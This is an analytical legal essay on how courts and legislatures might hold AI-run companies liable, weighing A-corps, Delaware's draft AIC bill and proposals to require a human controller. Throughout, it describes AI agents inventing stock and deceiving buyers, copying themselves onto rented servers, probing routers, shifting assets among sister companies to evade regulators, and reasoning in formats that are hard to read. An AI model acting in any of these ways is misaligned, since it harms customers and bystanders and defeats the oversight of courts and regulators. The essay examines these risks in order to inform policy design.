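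Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices it is suing over. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The court has not yet tested the state's allegations.

Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, observes that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. The state says it still struggled to get evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A bystander with one lawyer, suing a cancelled LLC, would have far less leverage.

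### The 21-day company under existing law

If investigators can identify the founder and the founder has $260,000, existing law may be enough. The bystander has a plausible negligence claim for $200,000, and a consumer agency could seek the buyers' $60,000 if the founder took part in the deception, or controlled the business and ignored the deception. Neither claim requires a court to revive the LLC. A founder who can be identified but has no money is a different problem, discussed in "Whether capital rules, insurance and fines deter disposable companies".

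The direct claims are useless against a founder nobody can identify, and AB 316 doesn't help, because it only restricts what a defendant may argue in court. (The section "Whether ownership registers find the person in control" covers identifying founders.) A founder abroad may ignore an American judgment unless a court where the money is held will enforce it. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, raises the case of an agent that has copied itself to a rented server and controls its own funds, though he concedes that nobody has documented one.

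Defenders of existing law can reply that human fraudsters also hide, move abroad and spend the money, yet nobody concludes that fraudsters need their own legal form. This reply is persuasive about missing founders, because a buyer who can't find the owner is no worse off if software, rather than a person, filled in the company's forms.

This view is weaker when nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Suppose the founder chose a reputable model, set sensible limits and checked the accounts, but the agent still invented stock and took orders for it. If a human clerk had done that behind the founder's back, the LLC would still have owed the buyers money it didn't have, but the buyers could have sued the clerk, and a prosecutor could have charged him. An agent isn't a person and has no money of its own, so the buyers have nobody to sue in the clerk's place.

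## The view that AI-run companies need their own supervised legal form

AI agents have no money of their own, so several scholars and officials want a new type of company for them to run, with a known owner, money set aside for claims and an authority able to close it. People harmed by an agent could then sue the company and expect it to have some money. Some supporters also expect such companies to last because the agents running them would have something to lose, but the 21-day company is a difficult case for that expectation.

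### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the fullest theory of such a company in *How to Count AIs*. The paper opens with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the change.

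AI-run companies lack two kinds of identification. Thin identity ties each AI action to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banking rules tie each payment to an identified customer. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty applies to the unit that did the harm.

Some legal scholars, such as Jack Balkin, think the only important question is how to divide rights and duties among humans, which requires only thin identity. Arbel and colleagues respond by imagining that a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree and the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The employee, who alone knew of the plan and could easily have prevented the deaths, would have had no legal reason to hold back. They argue that people who deploy agents are often in Wal-Mart's position, because monitoring every decision would cost more than the agent saves.

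Punishing an AI requires knowing where one AI ends and another begins. The article illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whichever twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to restrain Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything, and may give her property to Betty so that no court can seize it. To deter the twins, the law has to treat them as two agents if they don't care about each other and as one if they cooperate. This distinction is harder to make with software, since agents copy themselves, combine models from several developers and replace their parts over time.

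The theory requires only that capable agents act as though they have goals and change course when costs change, whether or not they are conscious. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to different legal penalties. Such a test can show that a model takes an expected penalty into account, but not that a real court would impose the penalty while the company still had money.

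### How an A-corp would work

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. Founders would have to disclose who owns it, and a change of owner would take effect only after public recording, as with land.

Each A-corp would have a secret digital key. The AI that holds the key could act for the company and issue tokens that give other AIs narrower powers. For example, one copy of an assistant might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another might be allowed to spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check the token against a public registry. An investigator could trace the router change to a person, because every token leads back to a key and every key belongs to a company with a named owner. The A-corp could not argue that a subordinate agent had acted outside its job, as an employer sometimes can,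 because the law would not recognise the subordinate as a separate agent.

This would supply thin identity, provided the named owner is the real one. The argument for thick identity is more ambitious:

1. An agent needs resources to pursue any goal, above all the computing power it runs on.
2. Under the proposal, agents hold those resources through A-corps.
3. The AI with the key therefore shares broad powers only with AIs whose goals match its own, and it monitors the others.
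4. If it misjudges them, they spend the company's money on their own goals, and the company can no longer buy computing power.
5. The companies that survive are those whose AIs work toward the same goals, so damages against the company fall on the agents best able to prevent the harm.

Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of one model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other copy compare car prices for the trip to the airport, but it would not hand over the ticket budget without good evidence that their goals matched.

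Owners of A-corps would keep limited liability. Arbel and colleagues think this would encourage people to use the form, and that making owners pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented would deter nothing. For other cases, they rely on veil piercing and claims against the owner personally. They would accept wider or even unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

They also doubt that enough people would choose the form voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator, and a money launderer may prefer a partner with no credentials. So they think the law should eventually require agents to use an A-corp for public-facing actions, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials.

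### Whether an A-corp would last

Under this argument, an agent has good reason to guard its money but much less reason to keep it in the same company. The 21-day company paid $55,000 to another company before the first complaint arrived. Whoever controlled that money would lose nothing if a court awarded damages against the empty LLC. If both companies were A-corps with the same owner, they would be like the twins who are happy when either succeeds, and a court would have to treat them as one. A register of owners might reveal the connection, but the keys and tokens would not, because each set belongs to only one company.

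Competition might favour short-lived companies. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money and disappear. But an A-corp that collects $60,000, passes most of it on and closes has not failed from its owner's point of view. If closing early pays better than staying open to answer complaints, owners who close early will have more money to start their next company.

The article deals with this problem mainly in two footnotes. In one, it argues that registration and capital costs would discourage AIs from forming a new A-corp for every copy of themselves, and points out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. AT&T is a poor comparison for an unknown battery shop, because it has a valuable name and customers who pay every month. The article also does not specify how much capital an A-corp would need, which determines how much the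 capital costs would discourage anyone.

The article concedes in the other footnote that an owner might take all the company's assets as dividends and wind it up. If the company was performing well, the owner might prefer to keep it and let the AI spend some of the money on its own goals. This helps only if the business is worth keeping. The article also lists "criminal evasion through identity-switching" among the objections it will address, but it replies only to those about anthropomorphism, betrayal by an AI that had seemed well behaved, and humans' loss of economic power.

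Reputation is a better reason to expect some A-corps to last. Suppliers who give credit and customers who sign long contracts prefer a company with a history, and its owner would lose that history by closing it. But the 400 buyers in the example evidently didn't need a good history, since they paid a shop that was less than three weeks old, and the bystander had no choice about dealing with the shop.

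### A holding company above the AI

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes using two ordinary companies to achieve something similar without a new statute. An AI runs the operating company, which can sign contracts and hold assets. A holding company owns and directs the operating company, bears the ultimate legal liability, and can veto the AI's decisions or shut it down. A human controls the holding company and owes legal duties of loyalty and care. Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, favours Cyprus or Malta because their law lets one company serve as another's director. A pilot in Cyprus is under development.

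The operating company's articles would limit what the AI could do with it. Half of the net profit would go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. The other half would stay in the company. The company would publish quarterly reports, keep secure logs of significant decisions and undergo an annual outside audit. A violation of criminal law would suspend the AI's authority immediately.

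The logs would help someone with a claim against a short-lived company, since they could show what the AI did and when. The promise of liability would help less, because a holding company is itself a limited company and can pay only what it owns. Brensing's description of the two companies includes no minimum capital, so a founder could leave both without assets.

Brensing considers the objection that this structure merely moves the accountability gap elsewhere, and replies that the operating company gives claimants one clear defendant and that courts can pierce the corporate veil if owners use the structure to avoid their obligations. A single defendant would spare the bystander a search through developers, hosts and data providers. But courts can already pierce the veil of ordinary companies, so the structure adds little to that remedy. Chesterman warns that personhood for AI could let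 human actors "hide behind synthetic fronts", and an empty holding company would give them another way to hide.

### Delaware's draft and the people behind it

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a legal form with a capital requirement. A state committee proposed the bill after a year of study. According to Spotlight Delaware, the principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger.

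Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, make the public case for it. They think a ban on AI-run companies would fail, and that without a lawful home the activity would move offshore or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. They would instead "wrap AI in legal form", which gives people who suffer harm a defined target. The committee's chair, Patrick Callahan, has likewise argued that agents already make transactions with no clear party to hold accountable. (Their opponents include critics of M-corps, Hoel and Aguirre's name for companies that AI runs with no human in control, whom "The view that every company needs a human who answers for it" covers.)

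The supporters have a stake in the framework. Nay's firm, Norm Ai, leads the public-private partnership that is developing it. Patibanda-Sanchez, as Secretary of State, would chair the committee that admits companies, and she told a June meeting that a new entity type would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Taxes and fees from more than two million companies already bring Delaware over $2 billion, about a third of its revenue. This revenue gives the state a reason to please owners, though none of these interests makes the design wrong.

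Zeberkiewicz described the liability shield as a company's incentive to take part. Spotlight Delaware asked him whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant. He chuckled, said "fair enough", and added that he did not believe a company would do that in the real world.

On October 26, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to request documents about the AIC, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Delaware Public Media later covered the request in *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026).

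State representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider the draft law until 2027, and it would then need three-fifths of each house. On November 19, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) described the law as still under consideration, with "a big transparency question".

### Getting permission to form an AIC

AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company would have up to 24 months to complete its test. A committee would decide on applications. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, lawyers and AI specialists. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide and could take another 30.

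An applicant must describe the risks to the public, disclose its key personnel's criminal convictions and civil judgments, prove that it has adequate capital, and explain how it would wind down the test. It must also swear that it can switch the agent off. It can ask for exemptions from state rules, but the agency that administers a rule can refuse. The committee cannot exempt anyone from criminal or consumer protection law.

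The definitions narrow the trial. Only an entity can apply, and an individual human does not count as an entity. The AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which must also be an entity, so it could not sell to ordinary consumers while in the sandbox. Before dealing with a business, it would have to disclose its member's name, the liability shield, the end date of the test and the fact that Delaware does not endorse it.

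| | Delaware LLC | AIC under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to form | Not needed | Committee approval |
| Owner | One or more members | Exactly one member, which cannot be another AIC |
| Owner's name in the certificate | Not required | Required |
| Starting money | None required | Enough cash or near-cash to meet the capital tests |
| Description of the business | Not required in the certificate | Reasonably detailed statement of purpose |
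| Registered agent | A named person or firm | Must serve more than 50 companies that are not AICs and have a staffed Delaware office |
| Yearly tax | $400 | $1,000 |
| Notice to creditors on closing | None in the dissolution rules | Optional |

Some of these rules would defeat Bayern's techniques for removing humans from a company. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, and two AICs cannot own each other. But the member can be an ordinary LLC, and the draft has no rule about who owns that LLC. A founder could try to have the AIC owned by a memberless LLC, or by one of two LLCs that own each other. The draft does not require applicants to name the beneficial owner on the application form, although the committee may add questions.

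The registered agent must forward legal papers to the AIC and to a human "member representative", whose contact details it keeps on file. The Secretary of State can set rules for verifying identities. Anyone who becomes the member or its representative permanently agrees to the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts over the AIC's business. These rules give the bystander a human to contact, but they don't ensure that the human has any money or made any decisions, and a nominee could fill the post.

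### Capital and the member's liability

The draft defines adequate capital through five requirements. The AIC must be able to continue as a going concern, have sufficient capital for its business and pay its debts as they fall due. It must also pass two numerical tests, in which *M* is the minimum capital amount:

- total assets > total liabilities + *M*
- cash and near-cash ≥ *M*

Liabilities include contingent ones, such as a claim that may or may not succeed. The Secretary of State would set *M*, and the draft gives no figure, so nobody can yet calculate how much protection it offers. ("Whether capital rules, insurance and fines deter disposable companies" considers the effect of such rules on behaviour.)

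The member must provide the AIC's opening capital and add more whenever its capital is inadequate, and a creditor can enforce this duty. Read literally, the requirement could be the strongest protection in the Delaware General Assembly draft. An AIC that cannot cover a $200,000 injury claim lacks adequate capital, so its member would have to contribute the difference.

Under another provision, however, being the member does not by itself make someone liable for the AIC's debts, "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to reconcile this with the duty to add capital, and a member who wanted to keep the money would presumably argue that the duty ended when the AIC dissolved.

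Under the draft, adequate capital protects the member against arguments that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or that it acted as the member's agent. If the capital is inadequate, a claimant may make those arguments but still has to win one of them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe a rule more favorable to claimants, writing that the member loses its shield if it fails to capitalize the company.

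Even if the AIC has enough capital, a member is liable for using it to commit fraud or a willful violation of law. A member is also liable for allowing business that it knew or should have known fell outside the AIC's stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" to include a violation by someone who did not know, but should have known, that the law prohibited the conduct.

Section 81-103 addresses the difficulty of proving what software knew or intended. A court would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. If the agent took orders for batteries that did not exist, the buyers would find it much easier to prove fraud against the AIC. But the presumptions do not extend to the member, so to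 hold the member liable for fraud, the buyers would still have to prove that it used the AIC to commit fraud.

A bill in Argentina would place more of the risk on the people behind the company. It would require a human representative and give the promoter, the person who sets the company up, unlimited liability. The company's capital would then matter much less to the bystander, who could claim the whole $200,000 from a promoter who had it. A rival Argentine bill is based on "responsabilidad humana", or human responsibility.

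### Closing an AIC

The member can dissolve an AIC at any time. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve one that lacks adequate capital, breaks the law, acts outside its purpose or has had no AI agent for 30 days. The sandbox administrator, who is the Secretary of State or a deputy, can order dissolution without going to court if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

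A closing AIC can set deadlines for claims. It may write to known creditors and give them at least 120 days from receipt to submit a claim. If it rejects a claim, the creditor has 90 days to sue. For other claims, including those that arise from events after dissolution, the AIC may publish a notice in one Delaware newspaper. Claimants have three years from publication to sue.

Neither notice is compulsory. An AIC that gives no notice does not get the benefit of these deadlines, but it can still file for cancellation once it has finished winding up, and the draft sets no minimum time for that. As with an LLC, the certificate does not have to show that creditors were paid. Claimants can recover money that the member received after dissolution, up to the amount it received. The rule does not cover an earlier payment to a supposed supplier, so the buyers would need another legal ground to recover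 the $55,000. ("Whether closing a company defeats claims against it" explains the general law.)

The duty to keep records can end before these deadlines do. The agent must document every action in a signed record, which could be excellent evidence, but the member has to keep the records for only two years after leaving the sandbox. If the AIC published its closing notice on the day the member left, the company might have lawfully destroyed the evidence by the time a claimant sued in the third year. The legislature could fix this by requiring companies to keep records until the last claim expires.

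Outsiders would also see little of the trial while it ran. The public can read an AIC's certificate, but not the applications and test reports that the committee receives. Officials may share these with other agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries, but private claimants are not on the list. A claimant could still request documents from the company in a lawsuit. The committee must publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports are optional.

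Nobody could appeal the committee's decision to admit or refuse an applicant. Delaware's administrative procedure law, which provides for judicial review of agency decisions, would not apply. This would make a short trial easier to run, but it would also prevent people living next to a dangerous business from challenging its admission under that law.

The AIC must also reimburse its member for certain losses from lawsuits over the member's role, unless the member broke its duties to the company or the rules on payments to owners. Any reimbursement would leave less money to pay victims' claims.

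### The 21-day company as an AIC

The founder of the 21-day company could not keep to the original timetable. An individual cannot apply, so the founder would first have to form an LLC or another entity to act as the member. The committee's normal 30 days are longer than the company's life. Selling to 400 individual buyers would break the rule on counterparties. The application would also have to describe the risks to the public, which might lead someone to ask whether anyone had tested the batteries.

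Suppose the committee approved the business anyway and the 400 buyers were small firms. Suppose also the Secretary of State set the minimum capital at $100,000 and the member contributed $101,000. The AIC would take in $60,000, pay $55,000 to the second company and owe $1,000 in tax. Other costs aside, it would have $105,000 left on day 21.

With claims of $260,000, the bystander would receive about $80,800 and each buyer about $61, compared with about $3,285 and $2.46 in the original example. If the member had taken the $105,000 during the winding up, the claimants could recover up to that amount from the member. A minimum of this size would leave the claimants much better off, but the bystander would still be almost $120,000 short.

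The member might also lose part of its shield because of the payment to the second company. If the batteries were worthless or never arrived, the AIC owed refunds of up to $60,000. It therefore needed assets of more than $160,000 and had only about $105,000. But the shield depends on the company's capital at the time of the harmful act, and the sale of the battery that caught fire may have come before the payment, when the AIC's accounts looked healthier. The parties would have to reconstruct its finances on the day of the sale, which makes the signed records especially valuable.

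A successful claim against the member might still produce nothing. The member must prove that it has capital when it applies, but the draft contains no express duty to keep that money for the rest of the test. If the founder had emptied the member LLC, the bystander would have to pursue the founder personally. ("When courts make owners pay a company's debts" covers that step.)

The buyers would have to sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery, because they would have accepted that court by trading with the AIC after the required disclosure. The bystander would not have accepted it, but the draft gives the same court exclusive jurisdiction over disputes "in connection with a transaction" in the sandbox. A judge would have to decide whether that phrase covers a dispute over a battery fire.

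A founder who wants to disappear would probably never apply to form an AIC, because the draft does not stop an AI agent from running an ordinary LLC, which offers the same limited liability without the capital or committee requirements. The AIC will appeal more to businesses that expect to still exist when someone sues, which are not the ones most likely to leave buyers and bystanders unpaid. The mandate that Arbel and colleagues favour would remove this choice, but only if banks, payment firms and online marketplaces refused to deal with agents that had no credentials.

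## The view that every company needs a human who answers for it

A founder who wants to disappear can choose an ordinary LLC over Delaware's supervised form. Some critics would therefore require every company to have a human who controls it and answers for what it does. The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose would have human owners, but they would not have to oversee it. The critics' rule would stop the 21-day company only if officials could tell a human who controls a company from someone paid to lend their name, and only if the rule also applied to companies formed elsewhere.

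### What a human in charge adds

Bayern, whose techniques remove every human from a company, thought the added risk was small because software can already do most things through one willing person or company. LoPucki (2018) replies in *Algorithmic Entities* that the willing person keeps such a company in check. Almost any human controller would refuse to go beyond some point. The government can threaten that person with prison, and friends and relatives can object. Someone who wants a hundred copies of the company must recruit a hundred controllers or put one person in charge of them all, and a shared controller gives a court grounds to treat the copies as a single business. Software with no human controller can copy itself into each new company for little more than the filing fee.

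The claim about copying has become stronger since 2018, but the claim about human scruples has weakened because developers now train AI models to refuse many harmful requests. LoPucki also says that nobody can deter such software from its goal, though he accepts that a threat may change how it pursues that goal. A damages award only needs to change how the software pursues its goal, so his view is closer to that of Arbel and colleagues than his tone suggests.

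A company also gives software a usable identity. Ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay, can collect its ransom in bitcoin without a company, but software needs a name to lease an office, open a bank account or order goods from Amazon. Creating a false human identity requires fraud, and business partners eventually expect to meet the person. Software can acquire a company lawfully, and nobody is surprised when a company sends a different employee to each meeting.

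Having companies in several jurisdictions also helps software survive bans. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of prohibiting companies without human controllers. Software with a company in all ten would keep one on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of keeping at least one would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. With 29 jurisdictions it would pass 95%. Governments often copy each other's laws, so the real chance may be lower.

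Keeping humans in charge has a drawback, which LoPucki partly acknowledges. Charities often ignore their donors' instructions, and a company run by software might follow them more closely. He still concludes that nobody should allow such companies, even as experiments.

### Where the law already lets software take control

Bayern thought that a corporation could not operate without humans, because corporation statutes call for a board of directors made up of human beings. LoPucki found that Delaware's statute allows a corporation's founding certificate to make other arrangements. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate gives it no board and puts another company, BA 230 LLC, in charge. Delaware accepted the filing. This is modest evidence, because a filing office doesn't rule on whether a certificate is valid, but several other scholars read the statute the same way.

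Most other states offer a similar route. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, which more than half of them have adopted, a sole shareholder can abolish the board in writing. Whoever takes over the board's powers also takes on the directors' liability, but that successor can be another company with no money. A partnership needs two partners, and both can be companies.

LoPucki also surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States. All eight require a new company to have owners and allow those owners to be other companies.

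| Company type, as of 2018 | Humans it must have | Who receives the owners' names | Can it move to another country's law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Nobody | Yes |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company (United Arab Emirates) | None | The public | Only by selling its assets |
| UK company | One director | The public | Yes, with limits |
| Chinese LLC | One director and one supervisor | The government | No |
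| German GmbH | One director | The public | Yes, with limits |
| Japanese LLC | One representative | The government | No |
| Indian limited liability partnership | Two designated partners | The government | Yes, in two steps |
| Swiss LLC | One managing director | The public | Yes |

Publicly traded companies are harder for software to control. In the United States only humans can sit on their boards, and anyone who controls more than 5% of the shares must disclose it. LoPucki concludes that an algorithm could keep its control secret only by committing securities fraud.

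Governments often don't know who controls a private company. When LoPucki wrote, most American states did not ask for owners' names when a company formed, so they had none to give the police. The United States and 36 other countries had agreed to make this information available to investigators, but a bill to collect it had been stuck in Congress for nine years. Congress passed an ownership law in 2021 (see "Whether ownership registers find the person in control"). In Europe, *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 member states on September 25, 2026, over rules on who may see ownership registers.

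### Thousands of sister companies

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, oppose legal personhood for AI in any form. *The Rights Monster* (2026) is mainly about consciousness, but it also examines the machine corporation, or M-corp. Hoel and Aguirre trace the legal idea behind it to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 allowed monasteries some rights but distinguished these rights from human rights because a monastery has no soul.

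Companies have since acquired many more rights. Hoel (2026) points out in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that an AI running a company can use all of them, including the right to spend money on elections, even if no legislature has granted rights to AI.

*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes how a group of M-corps might resist the law. In this scenario, thousands of them register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator acts against one, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Security engineers call this pattern a Sybil attack, in which one actor operates under many false identities, although here each identity is a real company that can sue.

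The supplier that received $55,000 may be a sister company of the 21-day company. If a court ordered the supplier to return the money after it had already paid it to a third company, the bystander would have to sue again. The group could move the money again by registering another company, which is easier than bringing a lawsuit.

The scenario, however, assumes that the companies can litigate as easily as new ones can be formed. American courts generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer. Thousands of simultaneous challenges would need human lawyers willing to sign them, and a court can punish a lawyer for a baseless filing. It is therefore more plausible that the group could move money than that it could flood the courts.

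Nobody can imprison an M-corp, so the worst it faces is a fine or dissolution. It can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while a human-run competitor must also consider that someone may go to prison. ("Whether capital rules, insurance and fines deter disposable companies" discusses fines that companies treat as a price.) Hoel and Aguirre call M-corps "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the law can enforce its rules against a corporation through its officers, who can be personally liable for what they do on its behalf.

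Prosecutors would also struggle to prove intent. A corporation's guilt normally depends on what its employees intended, but the evidence of an M-corp's intent would be in the AI's reasoning logs. These could run to millions or billions of documents. Investigators could use AI to search them if the logs still existed and people could read the reasoning. Markovic notes that some developers are training models to reason in formats that are harder to read. Hoel and Aguirre would ban such reasoning and give developers of opaque agents more of the liability.

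*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI acting through companies is less worrying because governments create corporations and can dissolve them, so every corporation already has an off-switch. This is true of a single company, but a regulator who dissolved one M-corp would leave its sister companies running. Also, only the jurisdiction that formed a company can dissolve it, so California could fine a Marshall Islands company or seize its local assets but could not dissolve it.

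No such group is known to exist. Markovic also cautions that Hoel and Aguirre are arguing for one side, and that Salib and Goldstein, two of the A-corp's proponents, have argued that giving AI some rights could make humans safer.

### What bans on AI personhood miss

At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, according to Hoel and Aguirre. Utah's 2024 statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for a list that includes AI, land, plants, bodies of water and nonhuman animals. Idaho passed a shorter ban in 2022. Chesterman worried that making machines "electronic persons" could let a manufacturer tell an injured person to collect from a machine that owns nothing, and these laws prevent that.

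Bans on recognizing AI as a legal person do little about an LLC run by software, because the LLC is the legal person and the software is property it uses. An official who wanted to apply Utah's ban to the 21-day company would find nothing to refuse, because nobody asked the state to recognize the agent. A judge might stretch a ban to cover a company with no members and no human managers, by reasoning that recognizing the company amounts to recognizing the software. That reasoning would be much harder to apply to a company with a human owner who leaves every decision to an agent.

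A ban on AI managers would go further than requiring a human to answer for each company. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, proposed to bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. The agent Manfred formed Aineko LLC, which is registered in Ohio. If Manfred makes the company's business decisions, a rule like this might seem to prohibit the arrangement. But Justice Conder, the developer, could reply that he is the manager and Manfred is his tool, and a court would then have to decide which of them was in control.

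Rhee has proposed a compromise that would let AI manage private LLCs and partnerships but require human managers for corporations. The distinction makes some sense for investors, since members of an LLC can negotiate who runs it, while people who buy shares on a stock exchange cannot. But it does not protect outsiders such as the battery buyers and the bystander, who had no part in the LLC's operating agreement, and the compromise would let an AI manage a firm like the 21-day company.

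### The paid figurehead

Hoel and Aguirre would require each company to have a human whom outsiders can identify, who really controls the company and who answers for its conduct. The rule would also cover companies formed elsewhere that do business locally. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. In 2018, Yampolskiy foresaw humans serving as figureheads for AI. Human owners already hire figureheads, and LoPucki cites two people who were each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. A director who worked 2,000 hours a year could give each of that many companies less than half an hour a year.

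Existing company law often requires a human without giving that human any control. India's partnership statute gives the two designated partners no function except to file the documents it requires and pay the penalties if the partnership breaks it. A British company needs one human director, but LoPucki points out that two corporate directors could outvote that person every time. A German director has wider powers, yet the shareholders can dismiss the director at any time.

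Switzerland and China come closer to real control. Swiss law gives an LLC's managing directors a duty of overall management that no one can take away from them, although the members can still dismiss directors they appointed. A Chinese company's supervisor checks its finances, serves a three-year term and cannot also be one of its directors or senior managers.

A definition of real control could combine the Swiss powers with the Chinese term of office. The named human would need the power to read the accounts and the agent's records, stop the agent, and freeze the bank account without asking anyone. The human would also need protection from dismissal, because if a second company run by the same software owned the company, the software could replace anyone who tried to stop it.

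A registrar or bank could test some of this before the company began to trade. It could ask the named human to stop the agent and restart it, show that they control the bank account, and list every other company they answer for. If each person could answer for at most ten companies, someone who wanted a hundred copies of the 21-day company would need to find ten people willing to take the risk, which would restore part of the labour that AI removed. Someone determined to lie about their other companies could still evade the limit.

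After a company has caused harm, a court can ask who gave the orders. British law calls someone a shadow director if the company's directors are accustomed to following that person's instructions. Under Australia's company statute, which *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, anyone who takes part in a corporation's decisions or can significantly affect its finances counts as an officer. Either definition could cover a founder who hid behind a hired director, but neither covers software, because software is not a person. If a figurehead director took every instruction from an AI agent, and no human gave the agent its orders, only the director could be held accountable.

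According to LoPucki, investigators said that front men in criminal cases usually confess when confronted. A confession helps if the front man knows who hired him, but someone an AI agent recruited online may be unable to name anyone.

The effect of this requirement also depends on what the human could lose. If the figurehead were liable for the company's debts, the claims from one 21-day company would come to $260,000, and those from a hundred copies to $26 million. A person with no savings might accept that risk for a fee. The threat of prison deters people without money better than debt does, but prosecutors usually have to prove that the defendant knew about the wrong or was reckless. Legislators could instead penalize the failure to supervise. Prosecutors could then rely on much simpler evidence, such as the fact that the named human can't say what the company sold or where its money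 went.

German law has a narrower rule of this kind for owners. Shareholders who deliberately or through gross negligence let someone manage a company who is legally barred from being a director must compensate the company for the resulting damage. A court would have to decide whether the rule covers software. An injured customer would benefit only if someone pursued the claim on the company's behalf.

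An honest founder who runs one business already has the required powers and would notice little change. The founder of the 21-day company would have to either pay attention to the business or break the law.

### Moving to a state with weaker rules

If one state adopted a strict definition of real control, a founder could form the company elsewhere and still sell to that state's residents. Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the state where a company is formed governs the relationships among the company, its owners and its managers. Courts adopted the rule so that a company operating in many states would not face conflicting demands about how to elect directors or hold meetings.

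LoPucki thinks the name is misleading because the home state's law affects many outsiders. That law also determines who can form a company, what they must disclose and whether a human must help run it. The buyers of the battery packs have an interest in all of this, but they have no say in where the company forms.

States compete for companies because registration brings in money. Company fees and taxes supplied 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004, and their share has grown since. According to LoPucki, a company can form anywhere, trade almost anywhere and keep its home state's rules wherever it goes. If businesses prefer fewer rules and can choose their regulator, he expects the competition to end with no meaningful regulation. If one state banned AI-run companies, they would just register in another state and pay their fees there.

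Recent events support part of this. In June, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, called for "non-human corporations" run entirely by AI agents (Landymore, 2026, *Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI*), and Delaware is considering its AIC. But the Delaware draft and one of the Argentine bills attach strict conditions, so governments that want these companies have not yet given up regulating them.

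An existing company can also move to another jurisdiction. The simplest way is to form a new company there, transfer the assets to it and dissolve the old one, and the transfer may not appear in any public record. Many places also allow a company to merge into a foreign one or convert directly. Delaware and Nevada let a company from outside the United States register as a local company while remaining registered abroad, so it can drop either registration if that jurisdiction becomes hostile. Six of the eight jurisdictions in LoPucki's survey allowed companies to move both in and out, and only China and Japan allowed neither. The 21-day company would not need to move, because its founder could form the next one in a different state.

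A state where a company does business still has several powers over it:

- **Its own laws on sales and injuries.** The internal affairs rule does not protect a company that sells a dangerous battery pack or deceives a customer. The state can also seize assets within its borders.
- **Registration to trade.** American states require an outside company that does local business to register and pay a fee. They can refuse, but they cannot interfere with interstate commerce, which includes shipping battery packs to customers from another state.
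- **A local representative.** The company must name a registered agent in the state, which at present can be a commercial firm that knows nothing about the business.
- **Access to the courts.** An outside company that should have registered and didn't generally cannot bring a lawsuit in the state's courts until it does. It can still defend itself, and its contracts remain valid.

Losing access to the courts would inconvenience a group of M-corps that relied on lawsuits to delay regulators, but it would make no difference to a company that planned to close on day 21 and never intended to sue anyone.

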